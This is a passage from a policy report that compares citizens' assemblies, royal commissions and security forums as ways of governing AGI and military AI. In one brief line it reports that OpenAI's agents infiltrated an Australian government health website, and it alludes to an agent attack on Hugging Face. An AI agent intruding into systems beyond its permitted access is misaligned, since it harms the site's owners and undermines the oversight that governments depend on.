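Independence would be hard to achieve. The Chinese government could probably prevent anyone from holding a free lottery on its territory, and a Chinese member who contradicted it might suffer for it at home. The US government would object too, because an assembly of 1,000 people that matched the world's population would have about 170 Chinese members and about 40 Americans. Organisers could give both countries equal numbers, but the assembly would then be less representative of the world. And if the inspectors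 had nothing reliable to report, the convention would add little as a witness.

### Landemore's three tiers

Given a few years, Landemore would hold face-to-face deliberations in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. The August essay assumes that may be too long, so it proposes starting with something quicker and adding the slower stages if time allows.

The first tier is a worldwide consultation through AI models. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach roughly a billion people, far more than any government can talk to at once. The organisers would use the models to ask people what they want AI to do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. Within months, AI would combine the answers into a draft "global constitution", a short statement of principles that most people could accept. The organisers could also report the results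 by region. People in Western countries might put privacy and precaution first, while Africans and Indians might care more about development and control of their own data.

In the second tier, people would deliberate online in real time, with AI facilitators. Landemore expects them to replace some of the first draft's recommendations. They would also check the reasons given for the others, since a model that summarises millions of answers may produce justifications that no person would give.

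The third tier would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies in every country, with referendums where possible. They would send their results to a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts. Landemore considers the UN the natural body to convene it. Public authorities would have to provide official standing, money and a commitment to act on the results.

Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because the people who use chatbots are not a fair sample of humanity, but notes that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because those corrections often took more than a century, and the first tier exists because there may be no time for the other tiers.

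The largest gap in the sample would be China, where none of the three chatbots is officially available. Landemore appeals to Chinese technology leaders too, and Chinese companies could run a parallel consultation. But they would need Beijing's permission, and their users might be careful about what they told a chatbot. The quickest version of the plan would therefore provide the most information about opinion in the United States, where polls on AI are already published every month, and the least about opinion in China, its main rival.

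The plan does not deal specifically with military AI. It would ask people what AI should never do, and their answers might well lead to a rule against letting it launch nuclear weapons, but the harder choices involve dealing with rival countries. A consultation on AGI's military effects would also have to ask people, for instance, whether they would accept slower medical progress in return for a verified limit on AI, and whether their country should keep to the limit if it suspected a rival of cheating.

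### Other designs

Some campaigners want to give citizens a role in existing talks. Citizens' Track on AI, which has about 30 supporting organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants to make community assemblies and global deliberation central to international AI governance. It launched its white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026), on 6 July, the day the UN's first Global Dialogue opened. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes three parts: engagement from above through global institutions, community assemblies from below, and a "docking point" where the two meet. By September the campaign had sent the UN its recommendations for the next Dialogue and was designing a toolkit for community assemblies.

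Linking a citizens' track to the UN would give citizens a regular audience of governments. But the resolution that created the UN Dialogue limits it to non-military matters, so a track that reported only to the Dialogue would probably have to leave out the arms race.

The campaign's interim secretariat is Connected by Data, a British non-profit. It had earlier set out five templates for global deliberation on AI: a citizens' review of AI summits and scientific reports, an independent global assembly, a series of local dialogues around the world, an online process for gathering views, and the addition of AI to the agenda of other assemblies. The first looks the easiest to start, since the scientific reports already come out regularly and would give members a specific text to discuss. Adding AI to an existing assembly could be nearly as quick. Tech Policy Press reported in March 2025 that organisers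 were setting up a Global Citizens' Assembly that would initially discuss climate change, and that they hoped it would eventually educate millions about AI.

One Project, which campaigns for participatory government, argues in *How to Make AI* that citizens' assemblies should have "real authority to set binding goals and constraints". According to a summary of its proposal, *Democratic AI to serve the public*, a Global AI Assembly chosen by lot would define safety standards and ethical limits, and the wider programme would share AI's economic gains and give the public equity in AI companies.

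In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, Kevin Frazier proposes a narrower body for the United States, a council of 100 citizens who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three model constitutions, the written principles that companies train their models to follow, and Frazier would tie the choice to federal contracts. Selecting constitutions rather than drafting them makes the council's job manageable, but it gives considerable power to whoever supplies the options. AI companies would supply some of them, and industry experts would also help write the council's training materials.

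| Design | Members | Main task | Source of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore's three tiers | Chatbot users, then online participants, then people chosen by lot | Write a global constitution for AI | Reputation, and exclusion from joint projects |
| Citizens' Track | Community assemblies and a global deliberation | Inform international talks | A formal link to the UN |
| One Project's Global AI Assembly | People chosen by lot worldwide | Set standards and limits | Binding authority, if governments grant it |
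| Frazier's council | 100 Americans | Choose three model constitutions | Federal contracts |

Frazier's design is the easiest to enforce because one government could adopt it alone. It could affect military AI if it covered the Pentagon's contracts, but it would not bind other countries' armed forces.

### Too slow for the technology

The French climate convention met on seven weekends over about nine months. A new frontier model can become obsolete in that time. The 40 members of a 2025 citizens' assembly on AI said that AI might be developing too fast for politics. EPFL, a Swiss technical university, has published their report.

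AI can speed up some of the work. Tang describes an online assembly in Taiwan at which about 450 people met in 45 video rooms while small language models combined their ideas, a job that would usually take human facilitators a week. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes running several juries in parallel. Neither method shortens the time people need to understand the subject and reconsider their opinions, and this learning and reconsideration is the main difference between an assembly and a poll.

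DemNext suggests that deliberation could be useful because it slows things down just enough for a decision to gain legitimacy and take safety into account. This benefit is limited to decisions that have to wait for the assembly. A developer doesn't have to pause a training run for the assembly unless a government orders it to.

An assembly is quicker than diplomacy. One that met in January 2027 could report by the end of that year, while the experts on autonomous weapons have until late 2028 to finish a text. A standing body with rotating members would be faster still because it would not have to recruit and train everyone before each new question.

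### Running it on the companies' platforms

Landemore's first tier depends on the companies whose products it would help govern. The August essay acknowledges this and cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey, a long-running study of public attitudes. The models often held more extreme values than the average respondent across the 88 countries surveyed, and in some cases they were more secular or more individualist than any society. They also tended to reflect less moral diversity than exists in the world. A "global" constitution that such models wrote might reflect the values of one small part of the world.

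It would also be hard to see how a model had turned millions of answers into a page of principles. Landemore suggests using a team of models, whose disagreements would leave a record, and perhaps tools that examine a model's internal workings. She admits that a few companies would still control the models. Publishing the questions and anonymised answers would be a further safeguard, since outsiders could then produce their own summaries with other software.

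Even so, a company could run a friendly consultation and then announce that the public had agreed to superintelligence. Company-run consultations are a reasonable way to find out what people worry about, but they should never count as the public buy-in that the Statement on Superintelligence requires. The September essay's requirement of independence from the companies fits this distinction, but it means someone else must pay for the assembly.

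### Recommendations without force

No citizens' assembly can oblige the United States or China to do anything. Landemore accepts this and compares the proposed constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which courts cannot enforce but governments and campaigners invoke. States that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or preferential supplies of chips and computing power.

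The Declaration gained its influence over decades, and many governments that accept it still violate it daily, as Landemore says. An assembly on AGI may not have that long to gain influence. Governments would also have to impose the proposed penalties. Since the United States designs most of the best AI chips, threatening it with exclusion from a chip-sharing arrangement would not work well. The threat would be more credible against a smaller state that wanted to host a developer.

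One Project's answer is to give the assembly binding authority, but somebody has to grant it, and a government is unlikely to let randomly chosen people direct its armed forces. It might agree to less; for example, a prime minister could promise in advance to reply publicly to each recommendation within three months and to put any proposed limit on military AI to a vote in parliament. The assembly would then at least force a public decision, which campaigners have struggled to do.

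### The people who were not chosen

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that the deliberation that makes citizens' assemblies attractive can also make them less representative. The members mirror the public at the start, but the evidence they hear is meant to change their minds, and by the end they may no longer agree with the people they were meant to represent. Everyone else has no good way to tell whether the same discussion would have persuaded them, yet they must obey the assembly's decision if it is binding. Lafont calls this blind deference and considers it a shortcut around the harder work of persuading the public.

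The objection is strong against One Project's binding assembly but much weaker against an advisory one. Lafont herself sees a use for assemblies that provoke public debate or challenge a government. The referendums in Landemore's third tier would also return the decision to everyone, which is one reason to take them seriously. The first tier is a less complete answer to the objection, even if a billion people take part, because each person would talk to a chatbot and would not have to answer other people who disagreed.

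*AI and Democratic Publics*, a Knight First Amendment Institute paper by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han, makes the related argument that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to sortition and deliberation, and too little to the lasting publics that shape how people act together. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell says many of the people involved in assemblies sincerely believe in them, and he rejects the cynical view that the enthusiasm is just for show. But an assembly disbands once it has reported, while unions, churches and campaign groups will still be there a year later to ask what the government has done in response. An assembly without such allies would be easy to ignore, so its organisers should involve them from the start.

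### Which tasks suit an assembly?

An August 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, avoids much of this dispute by dividing up the work. It argues that assemblies are very good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept. Members can take their time over such questions and do not need to know how a particular system failed. On military AI, an assembly could discuss whether a commander may ever delegate a decision to kill, or how much extra risk of losing control of AI its country should accept to stay ahead of a rival.

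Diagnosing a technical incident is a job for specialists. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators had to quickly reconstruct what the agents had done. A random group of citizens would have lacked the skills to do this, and a detailed account of the methods could have helped someone repeat the attack.

Emergencies are harder to assign because officials must act within hours, yet the public may have to live with the result for decades. The essay proposes that citizens help set limits beforehand. Under the deterrence scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, a government might have to decide whether to sabotage or even bomb a rival's datacentre. There would be no time to convene an assembly then, but one could have discussed years earlier what evidence a government should need before it acted, and whether bombing should be an option at all. Publishing the full answer might let a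 rival learn exactly how far it could go, so some limits would have to remain general.

Afterwards, citizens could judge whether officials had stayed within those limits. According to the essay, an assembly is as well suited to this as to setting the limits. It would be sensible to choose new members for the review, since the people who wrote a rule may be reluctant to find it a bad one. The reviewers would also need the relevant records. Companies and defence ministries are unlikely to hand these over voluntarily, so somebody with the legal power to demand documents and question witnesses would have to obtain them first.

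## The case for a royal commission

A royal commission could obtain the records that citizens would need to review a company's or ministry's conduct. However, the government that appoints it decides what it may investigate.

### How a commission works

A cabinet chooses the subject and the commissioners, who often include a retired judge. In Australia the governor-general or a state governor then formally appoints them in a document called letters patent. This normally contains the terms of reference, which list the questions and usually set a deadline. Commissioners have to stay within those terms, so a government can leave out questions it doesn't want answered.

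Under Australian, Canadian and New Zealand law, commissioners can summon witnesses, question them on oath and demand documents. Anyone who refuses or lies risks a penalty. British royal commissions have relied more on cooperation, and a British minister who wanted to compel evidence would now be more likely to set up an inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005.

Most hearings are public, but commissioners can close them to protect state secrets or personal information, and can keep part of their report confidential. Australia held a royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that used automated calculations to demand welfare repayments. By the time it began, the government had said it would cancel or repay more than 400,000 debts, according to *Robodebt* (2022), which reproduces the terms of reference. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, questioned former ministers in public, including Scott Morrison,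 who had later become prime minister, but her 2023 report had a sealed chapter about people she had referred for further investigation.

Governments can ignore a report or act on it slowly. More than a year after Holmes finished, a Senate inquiry into AI was still calling for ministers to implement her recommendations, and the Australian Greens supported this.

### What a commission could find out about AGI

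Nobody appears to have published a full argument for a royal commission on AGI, but the main points are fairly clear. Much of what the public knows about frontier AI comes from people with a stake in it. Companies decide which incidents to disclose, and ministers may be seeking investment from the same companies. A well-chosen commissioner would have no commercial or electoral interest in the findings.

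Testimony on oath would help most where a company's account is incomplete. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that after OpenAI's agents infiltrated an Australian government health website, the government called the company's disclosure inadequate. Officials from several agencies reviewed the incident and made 18 recommendations, which ministers accepted. A quick review made sense for finding security holes, but a commission could then have asked OpenAI's managers in public when they learned of the intrusion and who decided what to tell the government. It could also ask defence officials which decisions they already leave to AI, and what they would do if a rival seemed about to build AGI.

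The answers would form a public record of sworn evidence. Allies negotiating common rules, or a citizens' assembly, could start from that record instead of the companies' own publications.

Military secrecy makes this harder, but commissions have handled secret material before. In the 1970s the judge Robert Hope investigated Australia's intelligence agencies, largely in private. The government published some of his findings and created a new intelligence assessment office on his advice. More recently, the terms of Virginia Bell's inquiry into antisemitism, which followed the terrorist attack that killed 15 people at Bondi Beach, extend to the intelligence agencies. South Australia's governor also issued her a state commission, which shows that federal and state governments can act together (Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion, *South Australia Letters Patent*, 2026).

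Obtaining evidence from abroad is a bigger obstacle. When an Australian royal commission investigated Britain's nuclear tests at Maralinga and elsewhere in the 1980s, it held hearings in London but depended on the British government for many of the records. An inquiry into AGI would have the same difficulty obtaining documents held in California. It could summon a company's local staff, but they might know little about how the company trains its models. Britain is better placed than most countries because DeepMind is based in London.

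### South Australia's AI commission

Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, announced a Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence on 10 August 2026, soon after meeting OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple in the United States. He said he had been convinced within 72 hours of arriving there, according to Cyber Daily's *South Australian Premier announces Royal Commission into AI* (2026). The commissioners started work on 1 October and must report by 1 July 2027. The government expects to spend up to A$3 million.

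South Australia's Department of the Premier and Cabinet (2026) describes the three commissioners. Iain Ross, the chair, is an economist and former Federal Court judge who once helped lead Australia's trade union federation. Kate Pounder was the first chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, and has worked with OpenAI. Christopher Manning is an AI researcher at Stanford University and, according to Information Age's *South Australia names AI Royal Commission panel*, a partner in the investment firm AIX Ventures. Malinauskas signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on his American trip. These ties don't prove bias, and it would be hard to find experts on frontier AI who had never worked with the industry. But a commission on AGI would need strict rules about such ties, because its independence would be the main reason for having it.

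The South Australian Government's *Royal Commission to examine artificial intelligence* says the commission, a policy inquiry, should propose solutions rather than examine past events as a court would. The commission may therefore make little use of its power to compel evidence. The commissioners plan to invite public submissions, conduct surveys, and hold community forums and industry roundtables.

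Its terms of reference cover seven topics, which Mondaq's *South Australia’s AI Royal Commission* summarises:

- productivity, innovation and economic growth
- social benefits, and protection from AI's risks
- laws and policies for developing and using AI responsibly
- jobs and working practices
- schools, vocational training and universities
- simpler regulation for businesses, with AI's help
- public services, including health

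The commissioners must also consider AI's effects on trust, civic life and democracy, according to The Queenslander's *Former judge selected as nation-first AI probe boots up* (2026). Under the August announcement, the inquiry was to examine AI infrastructure and its use of electricity and water, but the final terms do not cover data centres.

AGI is not one of the seven topics, but the commissioners could still discuss it under jobs, since they can hardly assess the future of work without asking whether AI will soon be able to do most of it. They cannot consider defence, because the terms exclude matters that are mainly the federal government's responsibility, and specifically list national security and cyber security among the exclusions.

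South Australia could not have done much about defence anyway. The Australian constitution gives the federal parliament power over the armed forces, and a state inquiry has trouble getting evidence from federal officials. In 2020, the federal government resisted when a New South Wales inquiry into a COVID-19 outbreak on the cruise ship Ruby Princess summoned a federal official. South Australia has a strong interest in defence, since nuclear-powered submarines are due to be built in Adelaide, but Ross could not make the Department of Defence explain how it uses AI.

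The opposition leader, Ashton Hurn, called the commission a "$3 million headline" in InDaily's *SA govt spearheads AI Royal Commission as cost questioned* (2026). A parliamentary committee had already made 15 recommendations, including one for national AI laws, and Hurn asked how many the government had implemented. This was probably the committee whose call for submissions appears in Parliament of South Australia's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Malinauskas said the money was "chicken feed" next to what AI could cost society, and unions supported him. He is right that the sum is small, but Hurn's question deserves an answer before the commission makes new recommendations.

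Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, welcomed the inquiry but questioned how much a state could do about global companies. Syron reports in *Australia is getting its first major inquiry into AI* that Walsh still thought it could "kick start" federal action, as South Australia had done on social media. Anton van den Hengel of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning warned that heavy regulation could leave Australia importing other countries' AI, with less control over it.

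### Calls for a national commission

There seems to be no organised campaign for a national royal commission on AGI in Australia, Canada, New Zealand or the United Kingdom. The closest equivalent is a British proposal modelled on Mary Warnock's inquiry into human embryology, which began in 1982. In January 2026 Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, worried that the AI Security Institute was studying what AI does rather than what it should do. She asked for a similar commission on the ethics of superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the institute already studied AI's implications, and did not adopt the proposal.

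Three days later, Tarassenko (2026) supported the proposal in *Superintelligent AI Debate*. He thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and suggested that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, run the commission. He also noted that the AI Security Institute depended on voluntary agreements to test models, and asked the government to consult on compelling companies to cooperate. However, his commission would look at ethics, and he did not propose giving it power to demand evidence.

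The idea dates back to at least 2016, when MPs recommended a standing commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, industry representatives and members of the public, according to Out-Law's *UK government urged to establish new Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. A House of Lords committee later recommended Warnock's approach, but governments did not follow it, according to Parallel Parliament. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports that in November 2026 Burnham instead announced a committee on AI inside the government.

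Australia has preferred a parliamentary inquiry. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the country's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence made 46 recommendations, including a standing committee on AI and embedded evaluators like those Amodei wants. GetUp's *Stop the Stitch Up* called for a "genuine" parliamentary inquiry rather than a royal commission.

Carmichael (2026) argues in *Canada needs to bring back royal commissions. Yes, really* that the government should revive royal commissions, and says Canada has held only two in the past quarter-century. He draws on the political scientist Alasdair Roberts, who thinks they once helped Canadians plan for the long term, and mentions an open letter asking for one on "securing Canada's future". Carmichael is not writing about AI, but AGI would fit easily into an inquiry about Canada's security.

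In New Zealand, the privacy lawyer Gehan Gunasekara made a narrower suggestion, that parliament appoint a high-level group on AI regulation that would consult the public, according to The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy*. The government has instead asked the Law Commission (2026) to review how public agencies use automated decisions.

### Nuclear power, fertility treatment and modified crops

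Several earlier commissions investigated technologies that were new, dangerous or morally divisive. In the mid-1970s Britain's standing Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, led by the physicist Brian Flowers, examined how nuclear power would affect the environment. It took evidence from the industry and its critics. Flowers sat part-time on the board of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, so the industry could not easily dismiss him as an outsider.

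The 1976 report advised against a large nuclear programme until somebody had shown beyond reasonable doubt how to contain long-lived waste safely. The commissioners also feared that terrorists might steal plutonium, and that preventing this might require secret surveillance of workers and the public. Their inquiry into a civilian technology thus covered a military danger and a threat to civil liberties, as an inquiry into AGI would have to.

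The government responded in 1977 by giving the environment department responsibility for waste policy, and it later set up an expert advisory committee. Britain never built the commercial fast reactors that would have used plutonium on a large scale. But it soon ordered more conventional reactors, and it still has no permanent store for its most dangerous waste. High costs and weak demand probably did at least as much as Flowers to limit the programme.

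Canada's commission on new reproductive technologies was more ambitious but went much less well. The government appointed it in 1989, under the geneticist Patricia Baird, to recommend rules for in vitro fertilisation, surrogacy and embryo research. The commission sponsored a large research programme and heard from tens of thousands of people. But four commissioners objected to the way Baird ran the inquiry and went to court. The government dismissed them in 1991, which shows that a commission is not fully independent if ministers can remove its members.

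The report, *Proceed with Care* (1993), made 293 recommendations, including a national regulator and criminal bans on paid surrogacy and on selling eggs, sperm or embryos. The inquiry cost about C$28 million. Parliament did not pass a comprehensive law until 2004, and in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down much of it because those parts intruded on the provinces' powers.

In 2000 New Zealand asked a royal commission how it should handle genetic modification. The commission's terms covered ethical and cultural concerns, economics, treaty obligations and trade policy, according to New Zealand Gazette's *Royal Commission Terms of Reference*. They would be a good model for AGI, which also raises questions that no single ministry can answer. The commission's members included a former chief justice, a doctor, a scientist and an Anglican bishop, according to New Zealand Gazette's *Royal Commission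 on Genetic Modification*. South Australia's AI panel has no members from medicine or the church, and none appointed for expertise in defence.

The commissioners held formal hearings, public meetings and gatherings with Māori, and received more than 10,000 public submissions. Much of the public opposed genetic modification. The critical study *New Zealand's Royal Commission on Genetic Modification* quotes the commissioners as saying that their terms did not require them to run the inquiry "as if it were a referendum". This was a fair reading of the terms, but it did not satisfy people who had taken part hoping to stop the technology. Scoop's *A Tale of Two Commissions*, also hostile, says that the budget rose from nearly NZ$5 million to NZ$6.2 million without any help for public-interest groups, and that some speakers had too little time.

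The 2001 report by the Royal Commission on Genetic Modification covered public distrust of scientists and companies as well as risks such as cross-pollination. It recommended keeping New Zealand's options open and proceeding cautiously, case by case. The government broadly agreed. It had already arranged a voluntary moratorium on most releases and field trials during the inquiry. Parliament then banned most commercial releases for two years while it revised the rules, and let the ban lapse in 2003. The government also created a bioethics council, which the next government abolished in 2009.

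### South Australia's nuclear waste jury

South Australia has already combined a royal commission with a citizens' jury, a smaller or shorter form of citizens' assembly. In March 2015 the premier, Jay Weatherill, appointed Kevin Scarce, a retired rear admiral and former state governor, to examine the state's role in the nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mining and processing to nuclear power and waste. Scarce took more than 250 submissions, questioned over 100 witnesses in public and visited nuclear facilities abroad.

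Scarce's report of May 2016 found that nuclear power would not be commercially viable in the state in the foreseeable future. He saw a much better prospect in storing used fuel and other radioactive waste from abroad, which he estimated could earn more than A$100 billion in profit over the project's life. He recommended pursuing the idea but said it would need public consent and support from both main parties.

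Weatherill then convened two juries of citizens chosen by lot. The first, of about 50 people, met over two weekends and wrote a guide to the parts of the report that the public most needed to discuss. Officials then held discussions around the state for several months. The second jury, of more than 300 people, met for six days over three weekends in October and November 2016. It had to say under what circumstances, if any, the state should pursue storing foreign waste.

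Two-thirds said that it should not do so under any circumstances, and the rest would have accepted the project on conditions. Opponents said that Aboriginal people had not consented to having the waste on their land, and they doubted that the government could manage the project safely or on budget. They also distrusted the commission's economic forecast, which relied heavily on one set of consultants and on assumptions about what other countries would pay.

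The verdict was only advisory, and Weatherill then proposed a referendum, provided that both main parties agreed to hold one. The Aboriginal community at any chosen site would also have a veto. But the opposition Liberal Party had come out against the project soon after the jury reported. Without its support Weatherill could not proceed, and he abandoned the plan in 2017. The jury therefore influenced policy partly by giving opponents a strong argument and making it politically risky for any party to support the project.

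Supporters of the waste store could fairly say that six days was too short to overturn an inquiry that had lasted more than a year. But the jurors had reason to question the commission, and more technical evidence could not have resolved one of their objections, the lack of Aboriginal consent. Weatherill brought the citizens in after Scarce had settled on a preferred option, so they could only accept or reject it. An inquiry into AGI would do better to let citizens help write the terms of reference, then ask a new group to judge the findings.

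### When governments acted on the advice

The commissions that changed policy fastest recommended steps that ministers already had the power to take. Britain could move waste policy between departments, and New Zealand could tighten its rules on releases. Baird's plan needed a federal law that turned out to exceed federal powers, and Scarce's needed consent that the government could not secure.

A royal commission's report can influence policy even after the government changes. Carmichael credits Canada's Macdonald Commission of 1985 with laying the foundation for a consensus on free trade. A Liberal government appointed the commission, and a Conservative government later negotiated the trade agreement with the United States. An AGI commission's influence might also outlast the government that appointed it if the main parties agreed on its members and terms at the start.

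A national royal commission would suit military AI better than a state one, because a national government could quickly adopt recommendations about its own armed forces, such as who must approve an attack or when officers must report a malfunction. It could not make American companies slow down AI development, though sworn evidence might strengthen its case to the US government.

### Cost, delay and postponement

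Cost is a poor objection. Even the Canadian inquiry cost a tiny fraction of what governments spend on defence, and South Australia's has a much smaller budget. A serious AGI commission would cost more because it would need security-cleared staff and its own technical experts, but it would still be cheap if it prevented one bad decision about weapons.

Delay is a much more serious problem. New Zealand's commission took a little over a year, and Canada's took four. Warnock reported after two years, but Britain did not pass its embryology law until 1990. Carmichael replies that good leaders sometimes have to slow down and think. That is sound advice about taxes or trade, but it is less reassuring about AI now that forecasts put AGI so close. Australia's federal government announced plans for mandatory frontier AI rules on 10 November 2026, less than six weeks after Ross started work. A commission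 on AGI should therefore publish an interim report on urgent dangers within about three months and leave slower questions for later.

A government might also appoint a commission to avoid making a decision. How much harm this does depends on what happens during the inquiry. New Zealand's moratorium held back most uses of genetic modification while the inquiry ran, so waiting was the cautious choice. AI companies would keep training their models while an AGI commission sat, and would benefit from the delay. South Australia says its commission will not delay any state AI rules. A national government should make the same promise and set a date by which it will answer each recommendation.

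## What existing security forums have achieved

Most security conferences and summits end in speeches or a voluntary statement, and they can't compel people to answer questions as a royal commission can. They might still change what states do. Rivals can meet at a conference without either having to ask for the meeting, and a government sometimes later adopts an idea it heard there. A summit also sets a date by which ministers and companies need something to announce.

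It is difficult to prove that a forum led to an agreement, because officials like to sign agreements they have already settled publicly at a conference. A forum deserves credit only if the agreement would otherwise have come later or had different terms. Since this can't be tested directly, the best available evidence is documents that trace a government's position back to the meeting, or a comparison with a year when the same meeting produced nothing.

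| Meeting | Who attends | Who pays | What it issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halifax International Security Forum | About 300 people from democracies | Canada, NATO and other sponsors | Essays and a survey |
| Munich Security Conference | Leaders and experts, including some from rival states | Mostly companies | An annual report on security |
| Shangri-La Dialogue | Defence ministers, officers and scholars | Singapore and arms companies | Speeches |
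| Pugwash Conferences | Scientists, as individuals | An industrialist at first, later foundations and academies | Private papers and short statements |
| AI summits | Governments, AI companies and researchers | Mainly host governments | Voluntary declarations and company promises |
| Military AI summits | Governments, armed forces, companies and academics | Mainly host governments | Voluntary principles |
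| Capitol forum on AGI | About 80 legislators, officials and specialists | The Future of Life Institute | A report with policy options |

### Halifax

The Halifax forum is the closest existing model for a meeting of democracies. Peter Van Praagh, a former adviser to a Canadian foreign minister, runs it through HFX, a non-profit organisation in Washington, and Canada's defence minister hosts it. Guests attend by invitation, and the hotel closes to the public for the weekend. *This Year in Halifax* (Robertson, 2025) lists ministers, legislators, officers, diplomats, business people, scholars and journalists among the guests.

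The programme alternates between public and private discussions. The November 2025 agenda (HFX, 2025) has eight on-the-record plenary sessions, with titles such as "Democracies Deliver Dollars", and 21 dinner discussions under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

Atlantic Canada Opportunities Agency's *Grants and Contributions* records C$9.98 million in Canadian government funding for the 2025 and 2026 Halifax forums, or roughly C$16,600 per participant. That support has caused at least one argument about independence. A 2021 briefing note from Canada's Department of National Defence, *Halifax International Security Forum*, prepared officials to be asked why the government was threatening to withdraw its money over an award to Taiwan's president. It suggested they reply that the department had no say in awards and would keep supporting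 the forum, which did give her the prize. An AGI forum that relied on one government could face similar disputes whenever its agenda annoyed Beijing or Washington.

Only two session titles in the 2025 programme alluded to AI, and none mentioned AGI. Both sessions were off the record. One was about China, and the other had a single speaker, Amazon's chief legal officer. People evidently discussed the technology elsewhere, since Robertson came away with the warning that democracies might be ahead for now but that China was much better at scaling up innovation. He also complained that commercial firms, regulators and defence planners "rarely talk in the same room", a gap that an AGI forum would have to fill.

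*Security forum returns to Halifax* (Halvorsen, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the use of AI in war had become a central subject at the forum. Van Praagh told Halvorsen that people needed to discuss how to keep humans making the final decisions about weapons. The forum also published essays by two Ukrainians with different emphases. The human rights lawyer Oleksandra Matviichuk feared what Russian drones would do once AI was flying them, while Kateryna Chernohorenko, a former deputy defence minister, wanted AI to take on risks that soldiers now bear. *'Defence city' is complicity* (Van Beek, 2026) reports that the conference focused mostly on the technology's potential for growth and held a special session for defence industry leaders. Nearly 200 protesters outside thought the whole event was too close to arms makers. Their objection was a valid one that also applies to AGI, because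 companies hoping to sell military AI are poor judges of whether armies should buy it.

The clearest result of the 2026 Halifax meeting was a naval agreement unrelated to AI. On the last day, Canada, Germany and Norway signed a memorandum on developing, buying and maintaining naval equipment together. Naval Today's *Canada, Germany and Norway partner on naval defense equipment* (2026) reports that Canada also used the weekend to announce that it would put about $100 million into NATO's innovation fund. But the three defence ministries would have drafted the memorandum before the weekend, and Germany and Norway had been buying submarines together for years. The meeting gave them a deadline and an audience, which may have sped up the paperwork, but there is no evidence that it did more.

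The forum has also lost some of its most important guests. Earlier American administrations sent senior officers and even defence secretaries. AP's *Head of Canadian security forum warns world can no longer count on* reports that the Trump administration has kept Pentagon officials away since 2025 under its restrictions on think-tank events, though members of Congress still attend. Van Praagh opened the 2026 meeting by saying that the United States was no longer a predictable leader and that other countries would have to keep its ideals going. They could do so on many subjects, but a discussion of AGI's military uses would have much less substance without the armed forces that have the most money to spend on it.

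### Munich and Singapore, where rivals attend

The Munich Security Conference began in 1963 as a small transatlantic meeting. More than 1,000 people from about 120 countries, including the American secretary of state and China's foreign minister, registered for the February 2026 conference, according to UNRIC's *Munich Security Conference Chair*. The organisers have not invited Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

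The Munich Security Conference gets most of its money from companies. Its *Annual Report 2024* gives an income of €20.1 million, 79 percent of it from private-sector partners. Technology firms supplied 40 percent of that corporate money, about €6.4 million or almost a third of the whole budget, and arms manufacturers supplied 16 percent. To protect its independence, the conference doesn't let any supporter provide more than 8 percent of its budget. This stops one company from dominating but doesn't limit the combined influence of an industry whose members all want the same thing, as AI companies might on regulation.

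The report counts a nuclear arms treaty, New START, among the Munich Security Conference's great moments. Hillary Clinton and Sergey Lavrov exchanged the documents that brought the treaty into force at the conference in February 2011. Their presidents had signed it in Prague ten months earlier, and both legislatures had already approved it, so the conference only hosted the final step. The conference has a better claim to credit for the accord against deceptive AI content in elections, which 20 technology companies signed there in 2024. The companies had plainly timed the accord for the conference, but it committed them only to voluntary precautions.

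More useful conversations may happen at the Munich Security Conference's side events. The conference runs roundtables for 15 to 30 people, and partner organisations hold their own events. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai attended several on AI in 2026 and reported in *AI Side Events at the Munich Security Conference* (Jiang, 2026) that European and American experts were increasingly worried about terrorists and other non-state groups misusing advanced AI. A Chinese researcher can report this concern at home, where the government has reason to share it, though no policy is known to have resulted.

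The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, organises the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore each year with money from the Singapore government and sponsors such as Airbus, Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Private meetings are arguably its whole purpose. IISS (2024) counted 581 delegates that year and hundreds of meetings between governments, more than 90 of which it helped arrange.

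At the Shangri-La Dialogue in 2023, China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, shook hands with his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, but refused to hold talks. Li's successor, Dong Jun, met Austin there in 2024. Spill's *Chinese leaders skip Asia defence summit headlined by US* (2026) describes their meeting as the first substantive face-to-face talks between the two countries' defence chiefs in 18 months. That September, American and Chinese regional commanders spoke by video. The venue and organisers were the same in both years, but Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts. The forum was of little use for such talks until the leaders wanted them.

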